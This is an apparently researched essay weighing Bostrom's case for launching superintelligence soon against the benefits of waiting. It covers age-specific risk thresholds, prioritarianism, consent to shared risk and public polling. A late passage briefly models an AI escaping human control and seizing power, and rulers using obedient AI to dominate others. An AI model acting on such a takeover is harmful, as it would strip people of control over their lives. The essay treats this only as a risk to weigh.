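The commenter DaystarEld objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The paper covers many rates of safety progress and several discount rates, but treats longer life without superintelligence as a side calculation. DaystarEld argued that the tables recommending an immediate launch therefore assume a near-zero chance of a breakthrough, and that Bostrom should consider whether people now aged 30 or 40 might be saved some other way, since his paper is about the interests of everyone alive. A defender of the paper pointed out that Bostrom does model a fall in death rates. DaystarEld correctly replied that modeling the effect of a breakthrough is different from estimating how likely it is. Bostrom responded with his remarks on cryonics and longevity medicine but gave no probability.

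The waiting rule can show what probability would matter. Suppose that each year there is a chance b of a treatment that immediately gives everyone the death rate of healthy young adults. Someone who doesn't discount, and expects life after the launch to be no better, could then wait until the AI risk had gone. For them, a breakthrough is as good as removing all the remaining risk, so b adds to the rate of safety progress, r. The risk at which launching becomes best is then

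P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r + b)

The next table uses this formula and the real death rate of 0.76 percent to show how likely a breakthrough must be for waiting to beat launching now.

| Risk of launching now | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | Research removes 10% of the risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% a year (70% within ten years) | 2.4% a year (21% within ten years) |
| 10% | 5.1% a year (40% within ten years) | Waiting is already better |
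| 20% | 1.7% a year (15% within ten years) | Waiting is already better |

Even the lower figures look high for the next decade. The treatment would have to rejuvenate the whole body and reach nearly everyone, and as of late 2026 the leading candidate has been tried only in a few people's eyes. A smaller breakthrough, or one that spread slowly, would have to be even more likely. DaystarEld is right that the paper should have included a probability of such a breakthrough, but a realistic one would mostly change the conclusion in close cases. It would matter more if AGI were decades away.

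For impatient people, delaying the launch of superintelligence may not be worthwhile, however likely it is that aging will be cured without it. If they discount the future at 3 percent, life is twice as good after the launch, and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, launching at once is best at any risk below about 11 percent, even if a cure for aging has already arrived.

If people knew when a cure was coming, they could compare the deaths before that date with the expected deaths from launching superintelligence now. About 5 percent of people alive today will die in the next six years, and 20 percent in the next 23. So if a cure were certain to arrive in less than six years, waiting for it would save more of them than launching now at a 5 percent risk. If the risk were 20 percent, waiting would save more of them as long as the cure were certain to arrive in less than 23 years.

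### War and collapse during a wait

Bostrom also replied that war, a pandemic or a general collapse might come before superintelligence does. His table for a doubled death rate is an extreme version of this worry. It starts from 2.5 percent a year, so doubling adds about 205 million deaths annually, more than twice the toll of the Second World War. A smaller danger would still matter. One reader guessed that nuclear war and similar disasters have perhaps a 1 percent chance of happening each year. If such a disaster would kill half of all people, and a successful launch would prevent it, this adds 0.5 percentage points to the real annual death rate of 0.76 percent. With AI risk starting at 20 percent and falling by a tenth each year, the best wait before launch then shrinks from 11.3 years to 6.5.

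Longevity medicine would not remove this danger. If it cured aging but the chance of disaster stayed the same, the best wait would be about 14 years, by which time the AI risk would have fallen to 4.5 percent. Bostrom says that if people could be made safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favor a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

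## Whether older people should accept more risk

If a cure for aging arrived ten years from now, most 30-year-olds would live to receive it, but most 85-year-olds would die first. Bostrom therefore argues that people who are old or sick have a self-interested reason to prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and healthy do. He says the same of people who are poor or miserable, since they have less to lose. The waiting times given so far are averages over everyone alive, and the differences between age groups are large.

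### Acceptable risk at different ages

The waiting rule derived earlier works for one person as well as for a population. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, someone whose yearly chance of dying is m₀ does best if the launch comes once the catastrophe risk has fallen to

P* = (m₀ − 0.0007)/(m₀ + 0.105)

For someone with a 6 percent yearly chance of dying, this gives 0.0593/0.165, or 36 percent. It gives 12 percent when the yearly chance is 1.5 percent, and about 1 percent when it is 0.2 percent. Americans reach these three yearly chances of dying at about ages 82, 67 and 40 (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, *United States Life Tables, 2024*, 2026).

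The next table applies the rule to their figures and lets each person's death rate rise with age during the wait. The last column is for an impatient person, who discounts the future at 3 percent a year and expects life after the launch to be twice as good.

| Age | Yearly chance of dying | Launch once risk falls to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Launch once risk falls to, if impatient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
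| 20 | 0.07% | 0% | 23 years | 28 years | 11% |
| 40 | 0.22% | 1.4% | 15 years | 19 years | 12% |
| 60 | 0.88% | 7% | 6 years | 11 years | 16% |
| 67 | 1.5% | 12% | 3 years | 8 years | 20% |
| 80 | 4.6% | 30% | none | 3 years | 33% |
| 90 | 13.8% | 56% | none | none | 56% |

The threshold for a 20-year-old is zero because young Americans already have the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. They lose nothing by waiting until they are a little older. Impatience narrows the gap between ages because it gives young people a reason to hurry too.

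Illness can matter more than age. A 40-year-old whose disease carries a 25 percent chance of death each year should want the launch once its risk falls to 70 percent.

The commenter DaystarEld complained that the paper takes the viewpoint of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". The complaint is roughly right about age, at least for the timing models. Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year matches that of an American aged 74. The real world average of 0.76 percent matches that of an American in their late fifties, although half of the world's people are younger than about 31. At American death rates, a 30-year-old facing a 20 percent risk should want to wait about 19 years, compared with nine and a half for the world as a whole. The launch date that saves the most life-years in total is therefore too early for most people, who are outweighed by a smaller number of old people with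 much more at stake in the next few years.

### If medicine cannot restore the old

Age hardly affects the choice between launching now and never launching. An 80-year-old American has 9.4 years left on average, and a 20-year-old has 59.7. If a successful launch gives each of them 1,400 years, launching increases their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing them is below about 99 percent for the 80-year-old and 96 percent for the 20-year-old. Once medicine can reverse aging, everyone still alive can expect the same number of years, and the only difference for older people is that they are less likely to live until then.

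If treatment instead stopped aging without reversing it, people would keep the death rate they had at the launch. An 80-year-old would live another 22 years on average, and a 40-year-old another 457. Launching would break even with never launching at a risk of 57 percent for the 80-year-old and 91 percent for the 40-year-old, so the older person should accept less risk.

The best launch date changes too. A 40-year-old who waited a year would be left with the body of a 41-year-old and so lose about 25 years of expected life. Including this loss in the waiting rule raises the 40-year-old's threshold from 1.4 percent to about 35 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the 80-year-old. Young people would then have almost as much reason to hurry as old people.

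If treatment did nothing for people over 85, they would share the danger of a launch without gaining any years. Only a better quality of life could make the risk worthwhile for them.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Adding up life-years counts each year equally, whoever gets it. Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom gives the example of a rich person who needs a taxi but has no cash. A hundred dollars might help that person as much as it would help a poor person, but a prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor person.

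He argues that prioritarianism favors an earlier launch, because people who are badly off have less to lose and more to gain from the gamble, and those who are old or sick cannot wait for better odds.

People over 65 make up about a tenth of the world's population and about six in ten of its deaths. If the risk starts at 20 percent and the death rate stays constant, a rough calculation puts the best wait at 11.3 years. Counting older people's interests double shortens it to just under 8 years, and counting them half as much lengthens it to about 14. The best wait therefore depends considerably on whether old people really are worse off.

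The answer also depends on when a prioritarian assesses how well off people are. Bostrom weights people by how they would fare without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead weight them by how their lives turn out, and a failed launch would leave children with the shortest lives. Suppose the value of a whole life rises with the logarithm of its length, so that going from 5 years to 10 counts as much as going from 50 to 100. Compared with never launching, a five-year-old's break-even risk then falls from 95 percent to 51 percent, while an 80-year-old's falls only from 99 percent to 96 percent. This kind of prioritarianism gives the catastrophe more weight and so favors caution.

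### Four ways to compare the old and the young

Bostrom considers four ways in which the length of people's lives could affect how well off they are.

| What makes someone better off | Who counts as worse off | Effect on AI's pace |
|---|---|---|
| More years remaining | The old | Faster |
| More years already lived | The young | Slower |
| A longer total lifespan | Depends on future medical progress | Faster if progress is quick, slower if not |
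| Reaching about 70 (the "full cup") | The young | Slower |

He rejects the measure based on years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill both at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the dose just for having lived fewer years.

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports that people strongly preferred to save younger lives even when everyone saved would live equally long afterward. This does not refute Bostrom, because a person who dies young in such a case also has a shorter total life. In his example, the two lifespans are equal without the treatment, so only the years already lived can distinguish the two claims.

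Total lifespan is the more plausible measure. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* similarly argues that medical priorities should depend on a patient's expected age at death, not their present age. Bostrom thinks this measure favors speed in rich countries. If life expectancy keeps rising as it has recently, he says, people now around 80 will have the shortest total lives, since the young will benefit from decades of medical progress.

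At today's death rates, older people can expect to die at a later age than younger people, because they have already survived the dangers that kill some of the young. Arias and colleagues' figures imply that a 20-year-old American will die at about 80 on average, a 40-year-old at 81, a 65-year-old at 85 and an 80-year-old at 89. For the 40-year-old to live as long as the 80-year-old, medicine would have to add more than eight years, or roughly two years per decade. Gains in life expectancy in the longest-lived countries have slowed since 1990, so this measure could easily favor delay.

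Bostrom adds that the prospect of a breakthrough in life extension without superintelligence gives most people a reason to wait, but also strengthens the claims of those who would die just before it came. They would be very unlucky compared with those who lived to benefit, so a prioritarian would give their interests extra weight.

### The full cup and fair innings

On the full-cup view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living far beyond that age adds little. If years after 70 counted for nothing, a 40-year-old American without superintelligence could expect 28 more years that count, and just under 30 with it. The 40-year-old should then refuse any catastrophe risk above 5 or 6 percent, even if the alternative were never to launch superintelligence. If superintelligence also made life twice as good, the limit would be about 53 percent.

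Bostrom agrees that the view would justify a much longer wait, because success would be worth less and a catastrophe could deprive young people of years that old people have already had.

The view resembles an older idea in medical ethics called "fair innings", a term from cricket. The philosopher John Harris set the threshold for a fair innings at 70 and gave everyone below it equal priority. In *Intergenerational Equity*, the health economist Williams (1997) describes the feeling that anyone who misses out on a normal span of health has been cheated, while anyone who exceeds it is "living on borrowed time". He accepted what this meant for people his own age, and *One and done* quotes his call for "self-restraint by us elderly".

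Fair innings is about what people are owed compared with others, while the full-cup view is about how much another year is worth to the person who lives it. Bostrom points out that if living to 500 became normal, a fair innings would presumably grow to match, but a full cup would stay the same size. Someone who believes in fair innings can therefore welcome a cure for aging and still give priority to preventing deaths before 70. Roughly half of the people who die during a delay are under 70. Counting only deaths under 70, both during a delay and in a catastrophe, lowers the launch threshold from 6 percent to about 3 percent. A risk that starts at 20 percent would then take about 18 years to fall to the threshold, instead of 11.

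Bostrom mainly objects that the full-cup view confuses age with the things that usually come with it, such as illness, pain, loneliness and the deaths of friends. Few people want more years of those. If 80-year-olds and their friends regained their health and strength, it is hard to see why another year should be worth less to them than to anyone else.

Rejuvenation also undermines a common argument for favoring the young. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium* describes people choosing whether a 20-year-old or a 60-year-old should get a ventilator, without knowing which patient they will be. They should choose the 20-year-old, who will live about 60 more years, compared with 20 for the older patient. That reason disappears if rejuvenation would let both live another 1,400 years.

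He also cites evidence that old people value the time they have left. Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, asked 414 patients how much of a year of life they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month, although fewer than a third rated their quality of life as excellent or very good. But 6 percent preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current state. Survivors who were asked again a year later were willing to give up slightly less time than before.

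This is good evidence against the idea that people over 80 have had enough of life, at least among those well enough to be interviewed. But it is weaker evidence for an early launch. On average, the patients thought a year in their current health was worth 9.7 months in excellent health, so excellent health would make their lives only about 1.2 times as good. People so unwilling to give up time might also be unwilling to risk it, although the interviewers did not offer them centuries of extra life in return.

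Later studies disagree about how age affects such choices. The review *Preferences for health-related quality of life* includes a Dutch study in which older people gave up fewer years for better health and another that found no clear relationship with age. In *A note on the relationship between age and health-related quality of life*, Cubi-Molla, Shah and colleagues (2018) found that the oldest British respondents valued life in poor health less than younger people did, so they would give up more time to avoid it.

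The best case for the full-cup view is that by 70, most people have had the chance to grow up, fall in love, find work and raise children. A second youth would let them do these things again, but someone who dies at 12 never does most of them even once. It is reasonable to count those first decades for more, even if old age is pleasant and later decades are worth having.

Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, defends part of this idea, arguing that fairness cannot justify giving all old patients low priority because some of them have had much harder lives than others, partly through injustice. But people who die in childhood are always among the worst off. A failed launch would put some two billion children in that position, which is a strong reason to give extra weight to the risk of catastrophe. This reason holds even if a rejuvenated 80-year-old would gain a great deal.

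### Whether poor people gain from speed

Bostrom concludes that people in poor countries have less time to wait, on average, than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. He says that accounting for age narrows the gap in average remaining years but does not close or reverse it.

Bostrom's own method for the world as a whole, subtracting the median age from life expectancy at birth, suggests otherwise. United Nations estimates put life expectancy at about 62 in sub-Saharan Africa, 79 in the United States and 85 in Japan, with median ages of about 18, 38 and 49. The typical person therefore has about 44 years left in sub-Saharan Africa, 41 in the United States and 36 in Japan. The figure for Africa is probably too low, because people who have reached 18 have already survived the dangerous first years of childhood. In Nigeria, where life expectancy is only about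 55, the method gives 37 years, so the comparison with rich countries is closer there. But Bostrom's claim seems to be wrong about poor countries in general.

It holds up better when comparing people of the same age. Arias and colleagues' tables imply that Native Americans in their early forties have about a 0.7 percent chance of dying each year, compared with 0.25 percent for white Americans. The waiting rule gives thresholds of about 6 and 1.6 percent, respectively. But disadvantage does not always shorten life. Although Hispanic Americans are poorer on average than white Americans, at 40 they can expect to live three years longer.

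The better argument that poor people gain from speed is that their lives have more room to improve. A 20-year-old who discounts the future at 3 percent a year should want superintelligence launched at an 11 percent risk if it would make life twice as good, and at a 20 percent risk if it would make life ten times as good. This assumes that the benefits reach poor people soon after the launch, which is not guaranteed.

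### Concern for children and parents

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected in the online discussion that Bostrom's calculation leaves out people's preferences about others, such as wanting their children to have happy lives. Bostrom replied that the paper discusses this, and that people also want their parents to have happy lives, which favors speed. He thinks the two kinds of concern may roughly cancel out.

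If a 70-year-old and their 40-year-old daughter each cared only about themselves, the parent should want the launch once the risk had fallen to 14 percent, and the daughter once it had fallen to 1.4 percent. If each cared about the other as much as about themselves, both should want it at about 8 percent. Their concern for each other would bring them into agreement, but it would not change the best compromise between them.

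Each tie between a living parent and a living child runs both ways, but the concern may be stronger in one direction. Suppose the parent cares twice as much about the daughter as about themselves, while the daughter cares half as much about the parent as about herself. Adding up these concerns lowers the compromise from 8 to 6 percent. Many parents would die to save a child, and few would want the child to do the same for them, so family love probably favors a somewhat longer wait.

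A catastrophe would also kill whole families together. Parents who die of old age usually leave their children alive, and many find comfort in that. For such people, dying along with their children would be far worse than the sum of the separate deaths, and the waiting rule doesn't account for this. Success would let families stay together for centuries, but a few years' delay would reduce that benefit only slightly unless a family member died in the meantime.

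Bostrom mentions another effect that favors delay, though he considers it small. If a prioritarian gives extra weight to what old people want, and old people want their grandchildren to be safe, the grandchildren's interests gain some of that weight too.

### The ages of the people who decide

The people who control the launch might set its date to suit themselves. As noted earlier, Bostrom worries that leaders who are neither very old nor very sick could keep postponing it. Old leaders would have the opposite temptation. Donald Trump turned 80 in 2026 and Xi Jinping turned 73, whereas Sam Altman of OpenAI is 41 and Dario Amodei of Anthropic is 43. At average American death rates, a selfish person of 80 should want the launch at a 30 percent risk and one of 73 at 17 percent, but one in their early forties should wait until it is below 2 percent. (Rich and powerful people get good medical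 care, so their thresholds should be somewhat lower.)

By this reasoning, heads of government would be in more of a hurry than the leaders of the companies they regulate. But other motives may well matter more than age. Bostrom notes that some people could want to hurry for glory, profit or influence, which could easily outweigh a 41-year-old's interest in waiting. An old leader may think mostly of their grandchildren. Children have the most reason to wait but cannot vote, and what people of any age say they want may differ from what would serve their interests.

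Leaders who try to be unselfish can still misjudge what other people want. Tsevat and colleagues also questioned the relatives and others who would make decisions for the patients if they became too ill. On average, these people overestimated how much time the patients said they would give up for good health, and a fifth were wrong by at least three months out of twelve. A middle-aged official who assumes 85-year-olds have little left to lose could make the same mistake.

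## Who bears the risk of catastrophe and who gets the benefits

Bostrom's analogy between launching superintelligence and heart surgery is weakest on who bears the risk. A patient who chooses surgery risks their own life, but anyone who launches superintelligence also risks everyone else's, including people who would rather wait and people who have never heard of it. A closer analogy would be a surgeon who either cures or kills eight billion patients in a single operation, without asking most of them.

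### Consent to a shared risk

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) starts with a taxi driver who is waiting at an opening drawbridge and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing the driver, the passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman of OpenAI deciding whether to release a powerful new model, though Altman does not ask the people he would put at risk.

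The choice in the example is easy because the benefit is trivial, whereas Bostrom thinks the benefit of superintelligence is enormous. Suppose instead that one relative is having a heart attack and will die unless the taxi reaches the hospital five minutes sooner. Jumping would then reduce the expected number of deaths from one to 0.04. It may well be right to jump, but the driver should still ask the other passengers first, because the jump risks their lives too.

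Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated, and Häggström notes that their report found this very unlikely but called further work on the subject "highly desirable". The scientists who built the bomb went ahead with the test anyway, without asking the people whose lives were at risk.

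Medical consent is hard to extend to a whole society. If everyone had to agree, one refusal could stop any project that put the public at risk, a problem that *Risk Ethics* also raises for moral theories based on actual consent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, since people could not opt out. Medicine has not solved this problem for studies that deliberately infect volunteers with a disease, which could spread to their neighbors. According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, American regulations set no specific limit on the risk to these bystanders and do not require their consent.

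Häggström therefore asks for democratic approval instead. In 2025 he called for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he grants that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

A global majority is much harder to get than a win in a national election. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so even a landslide in an American election about AI would fall far short of a global majority, and no institution today could hold a world vote. A majority vote would make the decision more legitimate, as with votes on nuclear power, but it would not be consent in the medical sense, because people who voted against the launch would still be exposed to its risks.

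Häggström asks for a majority in favor of launching but not of waiting, although waiting also affects who lives and who dies. A cancer patient could ask who agreed, on their behalf, to ten more years without a cure. Häggström's standard therefore makes sense only if endangering people is more serious than withholding a cure from them.

Medical research limits the risks that even willing volunteers may take. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* explains that guidelines sometimes compare these risks to those of firefighting or donating an organ while alive. No ethics board would let healthy volunteers join a trial with a 5 percent chance of death, but boards accept more danger for dying patients. By this standard, how much risk from AI is acceptable depends largely on whether people alive today are more like healthy volunteers or dying patients.

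Jan Kulveit objected online that Bostrom's surgery analogy ignores the patient's preferences and lets a utilitarian planner decide whether and when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that analyzing the tradeoffs can still inform it. Similarly, he said, one can work out how different AI policies affect people's interests without settling who should choose among them. He added that the outcome will probably depend on processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the main question may be how people should try to nudge those processes.

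This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, since doctors also estimate the odds before a patient consents. But a doctor estimates the odds for that patient, whereas Bostrom's main tables give one date for everybody, which may be too early for most young people. Häggström says Bostrom's silence about consent suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". He does not oppose all paternalism, but he opposes trying to extend people's lives at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone.

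People also differ in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying this limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. He also notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the overall danger at 10 to 25 percent in 2023, far above Aaronson's limit.

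### Who has the strongest claim

Every driver puts pedestrians at slight risk without their consent. McCarthy takes it as clear in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* that people may impose some risks only with consent and others without it. Many philosophers believe in a right not to be put at risk, but Smith (2024) says in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that attempts to define it run into notorious puzzles.

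One way to justify a risk is to show that taking it is in the interest of each person it affects. This justification is especially important for children. *Does benefit justify research with children?* observes that informed consent helps to justify exposing adults to research risks, but children cannot give it.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) examines Johann Frick's version of this idea. Frick builds on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which says that an action is right only if it can be justified to every individual. Contractualists compare people's claims one by one instead of adding them up, so no number of mild headaches outweighs one person's death. Frick measures each claim by how much the person can expect to gain or lose before anyone knows the outcome.

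In Frick's example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralyzed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Frick prefers the riskier vaccine because it is the better bet for every child, even though about 1,000 children will die. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes, which favors the safer vaccine because somebody will almost certainly die if the riskier one is used, and death is worse than a paralyzed leg.

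Frick's rule favors the option that someone has the strongest individual claim to. If success gives everyone another 1,400 years, the rule favors launching superintelligence at a 20 percent risk of catastrophe over never launching it, because each person can then expect 1,120 more years on average, far more than anyone can expect without it. But people's interests conflict if the launch could instead happen in ten years, when research has cut the risk to 7 percent. Compared with waiting, launching now lowers a 20-year-old American's life expectancy by about 180 years, but raises an 80-year-old's by about 575 years and that of someone with a month to live by nearly 1,120. The dying patient has the strongest claim, so the rule favors launching now. This holds as long as the risk of launching now is below about 50 percent, however many healthy children the launch would endanger.

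That is a strange result for a theory meant to protect individuals. It follows from counting the centuries a person fails to gain the same way as the ordinary years a person loses. If only ordinary years counted, a catastrophe would take about 75 years from a five-year-old and one month from the dying patient, so the child would have a much stronger claim.

### Whether delaying a cure harms anyone

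In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, Barnett argued that pausing AI would probably cause "grave harm" to billions of people by delaying medical progress. Another participant replied that these people would only miss out on a benefit. Barnett answered that if someone prevents a cure from arriving in time, the patient is dead whether we call that a harm or a missed benefit.

Barnett's opponent said that a cancer patient can sue the factory whose chemicals caused the disease, but not a scientist who retired a year before they would have discovered the cure. Barnett replied that someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head does harm the patient, and that a government pause would also block medical progress by force. The opponent agreed about the surgeon but denied that force made the difference, because a surgeon who walks out mid-operation harms the patient without forcing anyone. The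 opponent added that forcing a scientist to retire wrongs the scientist, but not the people the discovery would have saved.

The surgeon is Barnett's best example, but it leaves out the danger to others. If the equipment might blow up the hospital, stopping the operation protects all the other patients. Barnett's opponent made a similar point about the side effects of developing a cure, and later conceded that anyone who dies is harmed. They still disagreed about whether the people who delayed the cure were responsible for that harm.

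People who think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one can disagree about how much worse. In the earlier example of a 5 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, launching now rather than in ten years causes about 280 million more expected deaths but prevents about 620 million from other causes. Waiting is better if causing a death is more than 2.2 times as bad as failing to prevent one. That multiple would have to exceed 11 if the risk started at 1 percent, and 110 if it started at 0.1 percent.

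Many people would probably say that killing someone is much more than twice as bad as failing to save someone. At a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, this belief could justify a ten-year delay even if it saves fewer lives than not delaying. At a very low risk, the belief could justify the delay only if killing were considered vastly worse than failing to save. Someone who refused to cause any death, however many lives it saved, would also have to reject vaccines with rare fatal side effects.

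### A 97 percent risk or the certain death of 97 percent

In Bostrom's simplest model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. One reader based an objection on this equivalence.

| | Never launch | 97% chance that everyone dies | Certain death of 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average remaining life | 40 years | 42 years | 42 years |
| People the launch kills | none | 8.2 billion or none | 7.95 billion |
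| People who gain 1,400 years | none | none or 8.2 billion | 246 million |

The average is 42 years in both cases because 3 percent of 1,400 is 42. Many risk analysts would also treat the two launches as equally dangerous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many fields is an expected value, such as the expected number of deaths.

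The reader argued that nearly everyone would be horrified by a plan to kill 97 percent of people so that the rest could live longer. The gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, the reader said, because the 246 million survivors of the killing could have descendants, while the gamble would probably leave nobody. The reader concluded that people should reject the gamble too, and added that the killing would still be horrible if a fair lottery chose the survivors and kept families and friends together.

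The same argument applies at lower risks. In Bostrom's basic timing model, launching AI can be the better choice at an 18.6 percent risk of catastrophe, which has the same expected death toll as killing 1.5 billion people with certainty.

Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are equivalent. This is a better defense of a government that does not stop a launch than of a company that carries one out. If killing is worse than allowing people to die, a company should give extra weight to the deaths its launch might cause, but Bostrom's tables treat them the same as deaths from old age.

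His other reply was that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes. A few people would live for centuries and everyone else would die, whereas the gamble leaves everyone alive or everyone dead. Someone who cares about equality of outcomes as well as equality of chances could consistently think the lottery worse than the gamble.

Rüger gives another reason to care about more than people's chances. In Rüger's example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate boxes and will either shoot one of them dead or fire at the other 25 boxes, scarring the people inside for life. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, a life with scars 9.5 and death 0. If nobody knows who is in which box, each hostage's life has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if he scars 25. Frick's rule therefore favors killing one person, but would forbid this if everyone knew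 who the victim would be. Rüger finds it absurd that hiding the victim's identity matters, and thinks contractualists should judge by outcomes, with some changes to Scanlon's original approach.

The lottery that kills 97 percent of people also passes Frick's test, since it raises each person's expected remaining life from 40 to 42 years. This is a good reason to reject the test. The comparison shows that longer life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch, because an atrocity could increase it by the same amount. It does not prove that the gamble is wrong, since someone may sincerely think a shared fate is better than mass killing.

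### If only some people get the cure

In Bostrom's models, everyone who survives the launch gets the same long life. He acknowledges that people in the leading country might benefit more than others, and that those who take part in a successful launch might make disproportionate profits, but he treats these questions as beyond the scope of his paper.

One of his readers asked what would happen if only billionaires, about 3,000 people, lived another 1,400 years. They would gain 1,360 years each, or about four million years in total. Spread over 8.2 billion people, that would raise average life expectancy by 0.0005 years, a little over four hours. The next table shows how the break-even risk depends on access if people without access still have 40 years left.

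| Who gets 1,400 years | Average remaining life if the launch succeeds | Break-even risk for the average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,400 years | 97.1% |
| 10% of people | 176 years | 77.3% |
| 1% of people | 53.6 years | 25.4% |
| 0.1% of people | 41.4 years | 3.3% |
| 3,000 people | 40.0005 years | 0.001% |

In the last case, the break-even risk is about one in 80,000 based on the average gain, but it is still 97.1 percent for the billionaires. If they controlled the launch and cared only about living longer, they could accept a risk nearly 80,000 times as high as the average gain would justify.

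Average life expectancy is also a poor guide when more people benefit. If a tenth of people got the cure, a launch with a 75 percent risk would still raise the average, but the other nine-tenths would face that risk for nothing. Unless their lives improved in some other way, they should refuse any risk at all. A majority vote would probably block such a launch if voters knew who would get the cure.

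The cure would very likely reach more than 3,000 people, because companies would want customers, voters would demand access, and a superintelligence could probably find ways to make it cheaply. A long delay for poor people is easier to imagine, since millions still die each year of conditions that doctors know how to treat. A cure that took 23 years to spread would come too late for about 20 percent of people alive today. That would be a terrible loss, but much smaller than if poor people never got the cure. But even a very cheap cure will not spread if the people who control the AI want to keep it for themselves.

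### Jobs, power and fates worse than death

Häggström expects AI to "wreak havoc in every sector of the labor market" even if it causes no catastrophe, and sees this as another reason to seek democratic consent. In Bostrom's model, hardship lowers the quality of life after the launch. A worker who spent ten years at half the present quality would lose five QALYs. That loss would be negligible for someone who went on to live for 1,400 years, but an eighth of what remained for someone with only 40 years left.

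A permanent fall in quality would be much worse. At a 3 percent discount rate, 1,400 years at half today's quality are worth 16.3 years, while 40 ordinary years are worth 18.2, so this person should refuse even a perfectly safe launch. But losing a job would not necessarily make life half as good, and many people would happily stop working if they received a share of the wealth.

Whether they would get a share depends on who controls the AI. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper feared that developers would make AI that obeyed only a few powerful people, who would then dominate everyone else forever. Another replied that rulers would have no economic reason to enslave people once machines were better at everything, and that even mostly selfish rulers might provide for everyone if it cost them almost nothing. The first participant answered that powerful people often want to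 feel superior, whether or not they profit from it.

Past rulers needed ordinary people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which gave those people some power to resist. Rulers with superintelligent machines would not need them. That would remove the economic motive for mass slavery and make it less likely, but people's safety would depend on the rulers' goodwill, and a few cruel rulers could do terrible things.

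An AI that escaped human control could also take power for itself. Bostrom notes that this would not necessarily kill everyone, so the highest tolerable chance of losing control could exceed that of extinction. A 40 percent chance of a takeover that kills half of all people gives a catastrophe risk of 20 percent. If the survivors lived 40 more ordinary years, the break-even chance of such a takeover would be 98.6 percent, compared with 97.1 percent if it killed everyone. Bostrom suggests that on his assumptions the tolerable chance of losing control could plausibly be as high as 100 percent. If half of all people died, that would require the survivors to live at least 80 more years on average, at today's quality of life.

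But a life under a hostile AI or a cruel ruler could be worse than death. Some of Bostrom's readers thought his models exclude this possibility as too exotic. Another reader objected that fates worse than death already happen every day, and that medicine able to keep healthy people alive for centuries could also make far worse fates possible.

Suppose a launch has a chance x of killing everyone and a chance w of making everyone suffer for 1,400 years, with each year k times as bad as an ordinary year is good. Launching is then better than never launching only if

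x + (1 + k)w < 97.1%

When k is 1, each percentage point of w counts as much as two points of extinction risk, because people lose a good future and get an equally bad one instead. When k is 10, each point of w counts as much as 11 points of extinction risk. A 9 percent chance of the bad future would then rule out a launch with no chance of killing anyone.

Even a 1 percent chance of centuries of suffering can lengthen the best wait. If a 20 percent extinction risk falls by a tenth each year and k is 10, adding that chance lengthens the wait from 11.3 to about 15.5 years, provided that research reduces both dangers at the same rate. But research that makes AI obey its owners could lower the risk of extinction while making it easier for those owners to control everyone else. Extra time would protect people from this danger only if they also used it to limit what the owners could do.

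## What people alive today say they want

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast. This is awkward for an argument that recommends speed for the sake of people alive today. If getting what you want is part of what makes your life go well, a policy that goes against people's wishes makes them worse off in at least one respect. Even if it isn't, people usually know a good deal about their own interests, so their opposition may be evidence that speed is bad for them.

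### Polls on the pace of AI

The 2025 Axios Harris poll came closest to asking about the tradeoff between speed and safety. According to Axios' *Americans to business*, 77 percent of Americans wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23 percent wanted companies to develop it quickly for faster breakthroughs, even with mistakes. The wording favors the slow option by describing it as getting AI right, which few people would oppose.

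In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten preferred a careful approach to AI development, even though the poll offered staying ahead of countries like China as a reason to hurry (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

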